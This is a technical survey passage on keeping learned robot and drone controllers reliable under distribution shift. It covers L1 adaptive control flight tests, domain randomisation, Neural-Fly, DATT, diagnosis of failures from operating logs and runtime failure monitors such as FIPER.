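The same training method can also help with different factors in different models. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares two base networks, Ovis-U1 and Wan, with and without its method, JAM, on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. With Ovis-U1, JAM succeeded on 71 camera variants where the baseline failed, and failed on 9 where the baseline succeeded. With Wan, the corresponding numbers were 31 and 28, so JAM made little difference. Wan gained most on tasks with changed robot poses, where the numbers were 45 and 10. This was the only factor on which Ovis-U1 did not improve.

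### Two changes at once

Fei and colleagues also applied factors in pairs to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each combination. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate without changes, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is a covariance among the successful trials, which simplifies to

$$\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2} .$$

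The measure is zero when each change multiplies the success rate by its own constant factor. For example, moving the camera alone reduces the rate from 97.1% to 59.7%, and changing the pose alone reduces it to 37.2%. If the two factors multiplied, the rate with both changes would be 22.9%. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values, meaning that pairs of changes did more harm than multiplication predicts. They conclude that robustness to each change does not imply robustness to combined changes.

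That conclusion holds, but the sign of the interaction depends on whether the losses are assumed to multiply or add. If they add, the camera would lower the success rate by 37.4 percentage points and the pose by 59.9, which together would leave no successes. Any success rate between 0 and 22.9% is better than this additive prediction but worse than the multiplicative one. Changing the factors one at a time does not remove the problem seen in the cart's failed run, where each fault's share depended on the order in which the faults were introduced.

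### From effects to causes on a real machine

Switching on one source in simulation shows that a change of a given strength alters the outcome for a particular policy. This is stronger evidence of causation than most experiments on real machines can provide. It also exposes mistakes in reasoning, such as assuming that a policy that handles every change of lighting will also handle new starting poses.

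The experimenter still chooses the strength of each change. If the cart's policy error and the slope each contribute 0.1 per step in the same direction, each accounts for half of the final offset. Doubling the slope raises its share to two thirds, even though the policy is the same. A further complication in LIBERO-Plus is that Fei and colleagues filtered and balanced its tasks and graded their difficulty by the success rates of four existing models. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a model called ABot-M0 on all 10,030 variants, and its success rate fell from 96.75% on the original tasks to 80.03%. The paper warns that the categories differ in difficulty and composition, so comparing them does not reveal the causes of the model's failures.

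How often each change occurs matters as much as its effect. For OpenVLA-OFT, a changed pose lowers the success rate by 59.9 percentage points and changed lighting by 11.3. Suppose that in a factory the pose changes in one run out of 100 and the lighting in half of all runs, never both at once. Lighting then lowers the overall success rate by 5.7 points and pose by 0.6, the reverse of their order in the benchmark. The simulator cannot supply these frequencies or the true size of the gusts and payloads, which have to be measured where the machine works.

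## Tests on real machines: separate correction layers and policies trained on varied conditions

Engineers use two main approaches to keep a controller reliable when a gust, a heavy load or a damaged wing changes how a machine responds. One keeps the original controller and adds a layer that estimates and counteracts unknown forces. The other trains a single policy on so many simulated variations of the machine that the real one should fall among them. Both have worked on real hardware. In a direct comparison on a small robot arm, they performed equally well, and combining them worked best.

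### Adaptive control on deliberately degraded aircraft

Gahlawat and colleagues cite flights of two aircraft as evidence for L1 adaptive control, the method that L1-DRAC extends. One is AirSTAR, a remotely piloted NASA jet built as a 5.5% scale model of an airliner. *A Piloted Evaluation of Damage Accommodating Flight Control*, by Cunningham, Cox and colleagues, compares nine control laws tested on AirSTAR in September 2010.

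A computer imitated damage by moving spare elevator segments and the spoilers to cancel the aircraft's natural stability. At the first level of damage, the aircraft no longer tended to return to its original angle of attack or to damp a roll. At the second, any deviation tended to grow. Both levels also halved the effect of the elevator.

The pilot had about 15 seconds to make an S-turn onto an imaginary runway at a safe height. He then rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is excellent and 10 means loss of control. In a separate test, engineers added delay to the control signals in 5-millisecond steps until the aircraft began to oscillate more and more.

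| Control law | Normal aircraft | Neutral stability | Unstable | Added delay that caused instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite adaptive layer on a linear controller | 4 | 4 | 7 | 65 ms |
| Linear controller, same team | 4 | 7 | 9 | 70 ms |
| Derivative-free adaptive layer on a linear controller | 4 | 6 | 9 | 105 ms |
| Linear controller, same team | 4 | 7 | 9 | 200 ms |
| L1 adaptive control | 3 | 5 | 7 | 105 ms |
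| H-infinity robust control | 3 | 5 | 10 | 185 ms |
| Linear controller that also uses the engines | 5 | 7 | 10 | 110 ms |
| Simple stability augmentation | 3 | 8 | 10 | over 200 ms |
| Direct pilot control | 4 | 10 | not flown | not tested |

Only L1 and the composite law left the pilot clearly in control of the unstable aircraft. However, L1 was the entire controller in these flights, so they do not show what it adds to an existing controller.

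Two other pairs of rows come closer to answering that question. In *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky flew a linear controller with and without the composite layer. These flights appear to be the first pair in the table. The layer improved the ratings by three points at neutral stability and two on the unstable aircraft. In the second pair, also from a single team, the layer improved the ratings by one point at neutral stability and none on the unstable aircraft, while the tolerated delay fell from 200 to 105 milliseconds.

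These flights varied model error deliberately, but turbulence also varied unintentionally. The composite layer flew in light turbulence and the linear controller paired with it flew in moderate turbulence, which may explain part of the three-point difference. The second pair flew in very smooth air. Cunningham and colleagues describe the study as an initial screening because it relied on one pilot and mostly on single attempts. They also warn against comparing design methods directly, because the teams balanced performance and robustness differently.

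Gregory, Xargay and colleagues describe one such compromise in *Flight Test of L1 Adaptive Control Law*. They widened a filter's bandwidth so that the aircraft would follow commanded angles of attack more closely. This reduced the total delay the aircraft could tolerate from 146 to 116 milliseconds, as the theory predicts. Quicker correction therefore leaves less room for delay, so an adaptive layer needs fast sensors and a fast computer.

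The layer also needs spare control authority, because estimating a force doesn't help once the control surfaces have no travel left. In a later AirSTAR flight, the commanded angle of attack rose towards 30 degrees. The elevator reached its limit at about 25 degrees, the ailerons followed, and the aircraft departed from controlled flight before it recovered. L1 had still allowed the pilot to stay near the edge of controllability for longer, which was the purpose of the flight.

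The second aircraft was a crewed Learjet owned by Calspan. Its feedback loops can make it fly like a different aircraft, and the L1 controller received no information about the change. *Learjet*, a web page by the Advanced Controls Research Lab, which developed the control law, lists 16 altered configurations, each with several levels of severity. F-16 and B-52 pilots flew the tests with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Cotting, Jeffrey and colleagues (2016) report in *Can I get L1 on?* that L1 restored consistent and safe handling in all the configurations, including some prone to harmful interactions between pilot and aircraft.

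The Learjet tests, like those on AirSTAR, used a human pilot instead of a learned policy, and pilots also adapt. The AirSTAR pilot avoided aggressive inputs when flying the unstable aircraft with L1 because of its large roll oscillations. A network trained only on the normal aircraft would not have been trained to do the same. The flights are good evidence that L1 can counteract large changes in a real machine's dynamics, but weaker evidence about how it works with a learned policy.

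### Training one policy for many machines

Domain randomisation starts with a simulator and a list of properties that the designer does not know exactly, such as mass, friction, motor strength and wind. The designer gives each property a range. Before every practice run, the computer draws a value from each range, and the policy then attempts the task on that version of the machine. Over many runs, training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to increase

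$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim P}\,[J(\pi,\theta)],$$

where $\theta$ is the list of drawn properties, $P$ is their distribution and $J$ is the total reward. The finished policy then runs unchanged on the real machine. A designer can draw starting states in the same way, so a single training process can cover disturbances, model error and unfamiliar starts.

The cart shows why a wide range can make such a policy cautious. Suppose its motor has an unknown strength $b$, so that $x'=x+bu$, and the policy is $u=-kx$. If training minimises the average squared distance from the mark after one step, the best gain is

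$$k=\frac{\mathbb E[b]}{\mathbb E[b^2]}.$$

If $b$ is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, $k$ is 0.92, and a cart with a normal motor ($b=1$) covers 92% of the distance in one step. If the range extends up to 3, $k$ falls to 0.49 and the cart covers only 49%, but it stays stable up to a motor strength of 4.1 instead of 2.2. Beyond that limit, each step overshoots the target by more than the last, and nothing in the policy corrects this.

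Varied pushes can have the opposite effect. Suppose the floor's slope pushes the cart by a different constant amount $d$ in each run, sometimes left and sometimes right. A policy that receives only the position cannot cancel the push with a constant correction, because the correction needed differs between runs. It can reduce the offset, $d/k$, by responding more strongly to position. When $d=0.1$, raising $k$ from 0.5 to 1 reduces the offset from 0.2 to 0.1, but some offset always remains.

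A policy can do better if it also receives an estimate of the current conditions. Ashish Kumar and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, rapid motor adaptation, for legged robots in 2021. It has three steps:

1. In simulation, a policy learns to act while it receives both the robot's state and the true conditions, such as friction and payload, which a small network compresses into a short list of numbers.
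2. A second network learns to predict that list from the robot's recent states and inputs. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator supplies the right answers.
3. On the real robot, where nobody knows the true conditions, the second network's prediction takes their place.

A short history is enough for the cart. Each step gives one equation, $x'-x=bu+d$, so two steps with different inputs determine both the motor strength $b$ and the push $d$. The policy can then use the correct gain and cancel the slope's effect. With random pushes it needs a longer history, for the same reason that an adaptive layer needs a filter.

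However, the second network is also learned, so its predictions can be wrong if friction or delay on the real robot produces histories unlike those in the simulator. The policy will then respond to conditions that don't exist.

### A direct comparison on a robot arm

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, tested both approaches on a Pendubot, a two-link arm with a motor only at the first joint. The task was to swing the arm up from hanging and balance it upright.

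They trained one policy with PILCO, a reinforcement-learning method that learns a model of the machine, and another with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns by trial and error without such a model. Neither training process included variations. They trained a third policy with SAC and domain randomisation, drawing motor strengths between 50% and 100% of normal and link masses between one and four times normal. They then ran each policy with and without an L1 layer.

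| Change to the arm | PILCO | PILCO + L1 | SAC | SAC + L1 | Randomised SAC | Randomised SAC + L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Motor at 50% | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 270 g added to second link | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Motor at 60%, 90 g added | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Motor at 50%, 450 g added | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
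| Rubber band pulling on the arm | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The fairest comparison is between SAC with the correction layer and SAC with randomised training. Each passed five of the six tests, and both failed the same one. SAC passed all six only with both the layer and randomised training. PILCO also passed all six with the layer, so the underlying policy mattered too.

The first five rows vary model error and the last adds a disturbance. The paper reports success or failure, not tracking error, so it doesn't show whether one approach balanced the arm more steadily. The comparison was also uneven because the randomised policy could use up to 6 newton-metres of torque in training and the ordinary SAC policy only 4.

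The test in which randomised training failed was probably outside the range that training covered. The heaviest second link in training weighed 440 grams, and the weights added for the test weighed 450 grams on their own. The exact margin is unclear because Cheng and colleagues give the bare link's mass as 110 grams for training but describe the 450 grams as 167% of it, which implies 270 grams. The failure fits the objection that randomised training offers no protection beyond the conditions it covers.

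Cheng and colleagues also tried a wider range, with motor strengths down to 30% and masses up to six times nominal. The resulting policies performed worse, even with a higher torque limit. Training without randomisation was easier and took far fewer episodes.

The correction layer needs a model of the normal arm in which the input enters linearly, and it can directly cancel only matched forces. A weak motor is the ideal case, because the layer can command more torque. But if the motor is at half strength, the layer must double the command, so a policy that sometimes uses 4 newton-metres needs a motor that accepts commands of 8. Extra mass on the second link also creates unmatched forces, since that joint has no motor.

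When Cheng and colleagues combined the approaches, they also had to reduce the bandwidth of the L1 filter in the test without changes to prevent large vibrations at the upright position. The randomised policy responded strongly to deviations, as the cart example would suggest for varied pushes.

They conclude that the two approaches can complement each other, and propose that randomised training concentrate on unmatched disturbances, which the layer cannot cancel. Training would largely ignore matched disturbances, making the policy less cautious. Unlike DRIP, this proposal divides the uncertainties themselves, according to whether the motors can oppose them.

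### A learned model of the wind's force

The layers discussed so far estimate the unknown force from scratch as the machine runs. In *Neural-Fly*, the layer uses a model of the force learned in advance. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, flew a 2.6-kilogram drone in front of a wall of 1,296 fans. They first recorded two minutes of flight in each of six steady winds, up to 6.1 metres per second. From these 12 minutes of data, a neural network learned how the aerodynamic force depends on the drone's motion. In flight, the controller estimates the force as

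$$\hat f=\phi(x)\,\hat a .$$

The network $\phi$ stays fixed and takes the drone's velocity, orientation and motor commands as input. The coefficients $\hat a$ depend on the wind, and the controller updates them continually from its prediction and tracking errors. During training, a second network learns to identify the wind from the output of $\phi$, while $\phi$ learns to prevent this. As a result, the coefficients hold most of the information about the wind, and there are few enough of them to update quickly.

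The recordings also contain a direct measurement of uncertainty-induced shift. The distribution of the drone's pitch angle changed with the wind, because the drone has to lean into stronger winds. A model trained only in still air would therefore have received states absent from its training data as soon as the wind rose.

In the main test, the drone flew figures of eight 2.5 metres wide, taking 6.28 seconds per lap. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres over six laps. The "varying" wind rose and fell between about 6 and 11 metres per second.

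| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional nonlinear control | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly without the learned model | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, model from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
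| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The experiment varied only the wind, but wind did not cause all of the error. In still air (first column), the conventional controller was off by 10.8 centimetres, half its error in the strongest steady wind. Neural-Fly reduced the still-air error to 2.9 centimetres, so some of its benefit comes from correcting an imperfect model of the drone rather than from resisting wind.

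The version without the learned model uses the same adaptation rule, so comparing the two shows how much the 12 minutes of data helped. Adding the learned model lowered the mean error by 22% to 43%, depending on the wind. It also helped in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, twice the highest speed in the recordings, although Neural-Fly's error there was three times its error in still air.

L1 almost matched the best methods in light wind but was barely better than conventional control in wind of 12.1 metres per second. O'Connell and colleagues attribute the limits of such methods to the filter's trade-off between lag and noise. Neural-Fly can anticipate part of the change in force when the drone turns, because $\phi$ responds immediately to the drone's motion. But lag alone may not explain the L1 result, because INDI and Neural-Fly without the learned model also estimate the force directly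 and had errors about half as large as L1's in the stronger wind. The tuning of L1 may also have contributed.

The learned model also worked on another aircraft. When O'Connell and colleagues trained it on a 1.4-kilogram drone and used it on the heavier one, the mean error rose by only 0.5 to 1.1 centimetres. A correction layer needs a usable model, but a model of a related machine may be good enough.

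Sensing remains important. Indoors, cameras located the drone to within about a centimetre, while communication and computing delays often reached 30 milliseconds. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and gusts of up to 4.9 metres per second, the mean error was 7.5 centimetres, twice the indoor error in a steady wind of 4.2 metres per second. Both the gusts and less accurate position data may have contributed to the difference.

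O'Connell and colleagues object that domain randomisation optimises average performance over many conditions rather than precision in the current one. Their flights did not test this claim because none used a randomised policy. Neural-Fly also has no learned policy, since its feedback controller is conventional and only its force model is learned from data.

### Demonstrations drawn from a tube

Tube-guided training prepares an imitation policy for disturbances by adding states from the expert's tube to the demonstrations, without using a separate correction layer in flight. Tagliabue, How and colleagues tested the method on a drone in *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC* (2021).

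They replaced the tube with a box around each planned state and took extra training states from it. Using every corner of the box gives $2^n$ states for $n$ state variables, while using the centre of each face gives $2n$. A drone with three positions, three velocities and two tilt angles has eight state variables, so the corners give 256 states and the face centres give 16. The smaller set worked better in most of their comparisons, perhaps because the network was too small to fit the larger set.

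The policy used on the real drone was learned from a single demonstration in a simulator without wind. The drone first hovered in the stream of a leaf blower, then flew a figure of eight past a row of leaf blowers. It remained stable in both tests, but the wind displaced it considerably while it hovered, much as a steady push displaces the cart even after tube-based training. The paper gives no average errors for these flights and proposes adaptation as the next step.

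The comparison with domain randomisation comes from simulation, because the hardware tests did not include a rival method. With wind-like forces of 25% to 30% of the drone's weight, plain behaviour cloning kept the drone within its limits in less than 1% of runs. Adding domain randomisation to behaviour cloning raised this to 95% but required 14 demonstrations. DAgger with domain randomisation reached 100% after ten demonstrations. Tube-guided training reached 100% after one demonstration, with either behaviour cloning or DAgger.

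These figures measure the number of demonstrations needed, which matters most when each one requires a real flight or a slow planner. With enough demonstrations, the best randomised policy did almost as well as the best tube-guided policy, with costs 4.1% and 3.8% above the expert's, respectively. The tube depends on a known limit on the disturbance and randomisation depends on a chosen range, so a stronger gust could push the drone outside either policy's training data.

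### Policies that receive an estimate of the disturbance

A single controller can also combine a correction layer with varied training. In *DATT*, Huang, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a policy in simulation while disturbance forces pushed a virtual drone. The policy received the true force as an additional input. On the real drone, the force was unknown, so an L1 estimator supplied an estimate instead.

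The policy therefore learns how to use the estimate, whereas the earlier L1 designs subtract it from the control input. On the sloping floor, the cart's policy could learn the rule $u=-0.5x-\hat d$, which returns the cart to the mark on any slope if the estimate $\hat d$ is correct. The approach can also help with unmatched forces, since a policy that receives an estimate of a sideways gust can learn to tilt the drone.

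Huang and colleagues used a Crazyflie, a 40-gram drone that can lift slightly less than twice its own weight. They hung a swinging cardboard plate from the drone and flew it in unsteady wind. The plate changes the drone's dynamics and catches the wind, so the test mixes model error and disturbances.

On smooth paths in these conditions, the error was up to 48% smaller than with a conventional adaptive controller. On paths with corners too sharp for any drone to follow exactly, the error was 34% smaller than with adaptive model predictive control, and the policy needed less than a quarter of the computing time. Both of the other controllers also used L1 estimates, so the improvement must come mainly from how the learned policy used them.

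The estimate was also necessary. Without it, the policy could fly a zigzag path with the plate attached but crashed when the wind was added. Training had included pushes of up to 3.5 metres per second squared in each direction, about a third of gravity, so varied training alone was not enough in this case.

The simulated pushes were also much steadier than real wind. The published settings imply that a push typically drifted by only about 0.3 metres per second squared in each direction during a ten-second run, so the policy was trained mainly against nearly constant forces. It could cope with turbulence because the estimator tracked the changes and because the correct response to a changing force at any moment is similar to the response to a constant one.

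Huang and colleagues also tried rapid motor adaptation in place of L1. It had worked on real legged robots, but on their drone it was less robust than L1 and more sensitive to differences between simulation and reality. This is probably because L1, an estimator from control theory, corrects its estimate with every new measurement instead of relying on patterns in simulated data. Rapid motor adaptation may still suit legged robots better, because changing contacts with the ground are hard to summarise as a single force on the body.

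A newer method, from Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas (2026), in *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control*, gives the policy more than the current force. It describes how the force varies with the drone's motion, in simplified form, as

$$\hat h(z)=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}\cos(\sigma\,w_i^\top z+b_i)\,\alpha_i .$$

The vector $z$ contains the drone's velocity, orientation and recent commands. The numbers $w_i$ and $b_i$ are random but fixed. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ set the force's size and direction, and $\sigma$ determines how sharply the force can change with the motion. In training, the computer draws new values of $\alpha_i$ and $\sigma$ for each run and gives them to the policy. In flight, it adjusts both at every step to match the force that the nominal model does not predict.

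This is domain randomisation over whole force patterns instead of single forces. Like Neural-Fly, it separates the form of the force from coefficients that change in flight, but it takes the form from random functions, so it needs no flight data. Training takes 50 seconds on one graphics card because the simulator supplies exact gradients. Huang and colleagues needed just over three hours on an older card.

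Zhou and colleagues flew Crazyflie drones with a swinging payload weighing 20% as much as the drone, in changing wind, and in and out of ground effect, the extra lift near a surface. The payload mainly introduces model error, the wind is a disturbance, and ground effect changes the dynamics depending on position. They compared the new method with DATT using an L1 estimate, DATT using rapid motor adaptation, and two kinds of adaptive model predictive control. The new method followed its path more accurately than all of them in every setting, by up to 30% on hardware.

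In simulation, the advantage had reached 60% to 70%. More cautious settings may explain part of the reduction. For the real drone, Zhou and colleagues penalised strong control inputs more heavily and cut the step size of the online updates to a fifth to avoid aggressive behaviour. The comparison with DATT changes both the description of the disturbance and the training algorithm, so it does not show how much each contributed.

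The online estimate is still limited by the training range. After each update, the algorithm moves any estimate outside the permitted set back to the set's edge. This prevents the policy from receiving inputs unlike those in training, but when a disturbance is too strong for the set to represent, the policy receives an estimate that is too small.

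## Telling the sources apart from operating data

An engineer can switch each source of shift on and off in a simulator. When a real machine moves outside its training data, the operator has only the log of a single run, with every cause mixed together. Wibowo and colleagues describe inferring the source from such data as still a problem for future research. For the cart, a complete enough log makes it possible to identify the source. Removing items from that log shows what information the operator of a real machine usually lacks.

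### An account of one failed run

In the failed run from the earlier example, the cart starts at 3 on the true system $x'=1.2x+u$, and the learned policy never applies more than 0.5. The log contains every state and input, and someone can ask the expert which input it would have chosen in each logged state. This gives two numbers per step:

$$r_k=x_{k+1}-(x_k+u_k),\qquad d_k=u_k-\pi^\star(x_k).$$

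As before, the residual $r_k$ leaves out policy error, which the expert's answer supplies as $d_k$. If $e_k$ is the cart's distance from the expert's nominal path, which starts at 1, then

$$e_{k+1}=0.5\,e_k+d_k+r_k .$$

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Part of the final deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting difference | 2 | | | | 0.250 |
| Policy error $d$ | | 1.000 | 1.050 | 1.110 | 1.885 |
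| Residual $r$ | | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.644 | 1.104 |

The parts add up to 3.239, the whole deviation after three steps. Older errors contribute less because the expert's rule halves them at every step.

The size of a source's contribution to the cart's motion doesn't show whether removing that source would have prevented the failure. Starting the cart at 1 would have been enough, although the starting difference makes the smallest contribution in the table. The sum separates cleanly by source only because the expert's loop is linear. On a nonlinear machine, earlier errors change the effect of later ones.

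### Does the residual repeat?

The residual combines model error with disturbances. Model error depends on the state and input, so it recurs when the machine returns to the same ones, whereas a random push does not. Write $r=h(x,u)+w$, where $h$ is the model error and $w$ is an independent push with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Two visits to the same state and input, with residuals $r$ and $r'$, then satisfy

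$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,(r-r')^2=\sigma^2,$$

and the average over $n$ visits estimates $h$ with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If the pushes have a standard deviation of 0.1, a model error of 0.05 stands out by two standard errors after 16 visits.

This test fails when disturbances are correlated. If each push retains 90% of the previous one, about 300 successive steps carry only as much information as 16 independent ones. A wind that blows all afternoon looks like model error, and so does a gust that always occurs behind the same building. Conversely, a payload that changes between flights but isn't logged produces different residuals in the same logged state, so it looks like noise. Strictly speaking, the test separates forces that depend on the logged variables from forces that do not. Confusing a lasting wind with a wrong mass may do little harm, because an adaptive layer can counteract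 both in the same way.

Feedback also makes the sources harder to tell apart, because the policy sets the input from the state. Suppose the model is $x'=x+u$. Under $u=-0.5x$, a system whose dynamics differ from the model, $x'=1.2x+u$, and one with a weak motor, $x'=x+0.6u$, both reduce to $x'=0.7x$ and produce identical logs. Adding a test input of 0.1 distinguishes them, because it changes the residual by −0.04 on the cart with the weak motor and not at all on the other.

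Many states occur only once in operating data. A drone with eight state variables, each divided into ten bands, has 100 million possible combinations, and an hour of flight at 100 records per second covers at most 360,000 of them. An engineer can fit a smooth function to the residuals instead of waiting for exact repeats, but the share attributed to model error then depends on how smooth the function is assumed to be. Repeats are scarcest in the states that matter most, because a failing machine passes through unfamiliar states and does not return to them.

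### Unmatched effects, absent experts and recorded starts

On the sloping floor, the recorded input was enough to distinguish a biased policy from a steady push, but that check works only for matched forces. In the earlier example of the motorised cart on a conveyor belt, with the rule $u=-p-2v$, a headwind of 0.2 leaves the cart at rest at $p=0.2$ with a motor command of −0.2. A belt speed of 0.1 also leaves it at $p=0.2$, but with a command of 0, and so does a constant policy error of 0.2 on a stationary belt. The last two cases have the same position and command, but the cart's speed relative to the belt is −0.1 with the moving belt and 0 with the policy error. Similarly, a machine with L1-DRAC should log its full force estimate as well as the correction it applies, because the correction leaves out the unmatched part.

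Policy error is the easiest source to measure when the expert is a program that engineers can run on the log afterwards. Human experts can rarely do this, so some engineers train several policies on the same data and use the disagreement among them as a substitute for measured error. For example, the three rules that fit the cart's demonstrations disagree at 3, which is a clear sign of missing data there. But if every policy has learned the same constant error of 0.1, they agree perfectly and the error goes undetected.

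The log shows the starting state directly if it begins early enough and the sensors are accurate. The cart's start at 3 is clearly unfamiliar, but a start at 0.95 could come from the old distribution or from a new one concentrated near 1. Three runs that all start between 0.9 and 1 are strong evidence against the old distribution, which would produce three such starts only once in 8,000 times.

### Running the failure again

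Rerunning the episode with one thing changed tests whether the machine would still have failed, which the step-by-step account does not. Two reruns from the recorded start are especially useful. One runs the learned policy on the nominal model, and the other runs the expert on the true machine. In the cart's case both recover, so neither the policy error nor the model error was enough by itself to cause the failure. These reruns don't determine how much of the failure to attribute to each source, because that depends on the order in which the changes are made.

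An engineer cannot repeat a gust to see how the expert would have handled it, but can add the logged residuals to the nominal model and run the expert on the result. If the residuals came from gusts, this gives exactly the run the expert would have had. If they came from model error, it does not, because the expert would have visited different states and met different forces there. For the failed cart, replaying the logged residuals puts the expert at 1.479 after three steps, whereas on the true system it would be at 1.029. The engineer can therefore rely on the replay only after establishing whether the residuals came from gusts or model error, which is part of the diagnosis the replay is meant to provide.

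*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (Jia, 2026) studies an easier case, a robot arm in a simulator. The expert was Octo-Base, a general-purpose robot policy with 12 layers, and the learner was a copy with 8. On recorded trajectories, the copy predicted gripper commands with 99.6% of the original's accuracy and had the same error in the direction of movement. When each policy controlled the arm from the same 72 starting configurations, the original completed the task 40 times and the copy never completed it.

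Both ran on the same machine from the same starts, so the difference comes from the policy. This comparison cannot explain the 32 attempts in which the original also failed.

The flaw inside the policy was harder to find. Neither further training nor more recordings from the same kind of robot helped. Jia also added constant corrections to the copy's commands, but none restored the task, which rules out a fixed bias like the cart's 0.1. The copy improved when half of its training data was replaced with the original policy's successful runs in the simulator where the copy had failed. On configurations held back for the final test, the repaired copy succeeded 18 times out of 36, and the original 17. This is one policy on one task, and because the new data contained only successes, it is unclear whether the improvement came mainly from using data from that simulator or from selecting successful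 runs.

Checking a policy on logged states, without letting its outputs move the machine, would have missed this failure. Such a check can even rank policies in the wrong order. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), when a robot's position readings had a persistent error of 10 millimetres, the policy that looked most robust on recorded data was the most fragile once it controlled the robot.

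Simulated reruns need the same care with the simulator. *CAPE* (2026) compares vehicle controllers by keeping their settings fixed and changing the vehicle model. It uses additional runs to separate the effect of the model inside the controller from that of the model that simulates the vehicle. *WorldFailBench* (2026) runs the same policy from matching starts in a reference environment and in a world model, a network that generates the robot's next camera image, to see whether the failures match. *SC3-Eval* (2026) reports that when generated images are plausible but inconsistent, small discrepancies build up and the rerun tends to end in a different kind of failure from the real one. An investigator could then diagnose a fault that exists only in the rerun.

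### Alarms that name no cause

Most monitors for learned policies detect that something is abnormal without diagnosing the cause. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the monitor scores how unusual the recent images and actions are, compares the score with a threshold set from successful runs, and outputs either "abnormal" or "nominal".

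*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines two scores in a monitor called FIPER. The first score measures how much a small network's outputs differ from those of a fixed random network, which the small network learned to reproduce on images from successful runs. The outputs differ on unfamiliar images. The second score measures how widely the policy's possible next actions scatter when many are sampled. FIPER raises an alarm when both scores stay high over a short window.

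Across three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER had an average balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 for four earlier monitors. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures that a monitor catches and the share of successful runs that it does not flag. One earlier monitor left only 24% of successful runs unflagged. The table shows how much FIPER's results depend on its settings. The last column is calculated from the published rates, assuming that the robot fails in 5% of its runs.

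| Alarm when | Type of threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Time of alarm, as share of longest run | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 | 19% |
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 87% | 0.45 | 19% |
| Both scores are high | Time-varying | 91% | 65% | 0.30 | 12% |
| Either score is high | Band | 98% | 18% | 0.08 | 6% |
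| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 43% | 0.20 | 8% |
| Either score is high | Time-varying | 100% | 5% | 0.02 | 5% |

Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms during successful runs under familiar conditions. The limit applies to the band and the constant threshold but not to the time-varying threshold, which produced their main result. They also chose the window length and threshold type by performance on the same five tasks, so the method may perform less well on a new task.

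The alarm does not indicate the source of the shift. In a test where a robot folds a rope, Römer and colleagues changed the rope's starting shape and twisted the rope, which altered how it bends. The new shape is an unfamiliar start and the altered bending is closer to model error, but both lead to the same warning. A policy that is confidently wrong may cause no warning. The cart's policy gives exactly one input in each state, so its outputs never scatter, and a monitor that needs both signs would give no warning while the cart ran away.

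The missing diagnosis matters when the robot has to respond. *Rewind-IL* (2026) criticises earlier monitors for only detecting problems, and after an alarm it returns the robot to an earlier, recognised state to try again. This suits a single knock. But under a lasting push of 0.6, a cart returned to the mark passes 1 again within three steps, and the policy that levels off there loses the cart again.

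### Keeping the machine near its data

Another response is to prevent the machine from leaving its data in the first place. The obvious method is to allow only inputs that are common in the recordings for the current state. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, explain why this is not enough: a well-recorded state can lead unavoidably to an unrecorded one. Their remedy looks at the whole future. If $P(x,u)$ is the density of the training data, the function

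$$G(x_0,u_0)=\min_{u_1,u_2,\dots}\ \max_{t\ge0}\ \big[-\log P(x_t,u_t)\big]$$

gives the least familiar point that the machine must pass through, even with the best choice of later inputs. If $G$ is below some level now, inputs exist that keep it below that level for ever. This extends the idea of a Lyapunov function from staying near a target to staying near the data.

The cart with $x'=1.6x+u$ illustrates the difference. Suppose the recordings cover all states between −1 and 1, with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 equally common in each state. At 0.9 the cart is inside the recorded range, but even with the strongest recorded input it moves outward, to 0.94 and then 1.004. From 0.8 the same input brings it back to 0.78. An input of −0.5 just holds the cart in place at the boundary, 0.83. $G$ therefore rejects the states between 0.83 and 1, all of which a density model accepts.

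Kang and colleagues learn $G$ from recorded transitions and use it to restrict a planner that relies on a learned model. They tested it on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and a model of blood glucose control. In all three, the planner earned more reward with this restriction than with a density model, a limit on disagreement among several learned models, or no restriction. The level still needs tuning, because when it was too strict, the hopping robot stayed close to its data by standing still.

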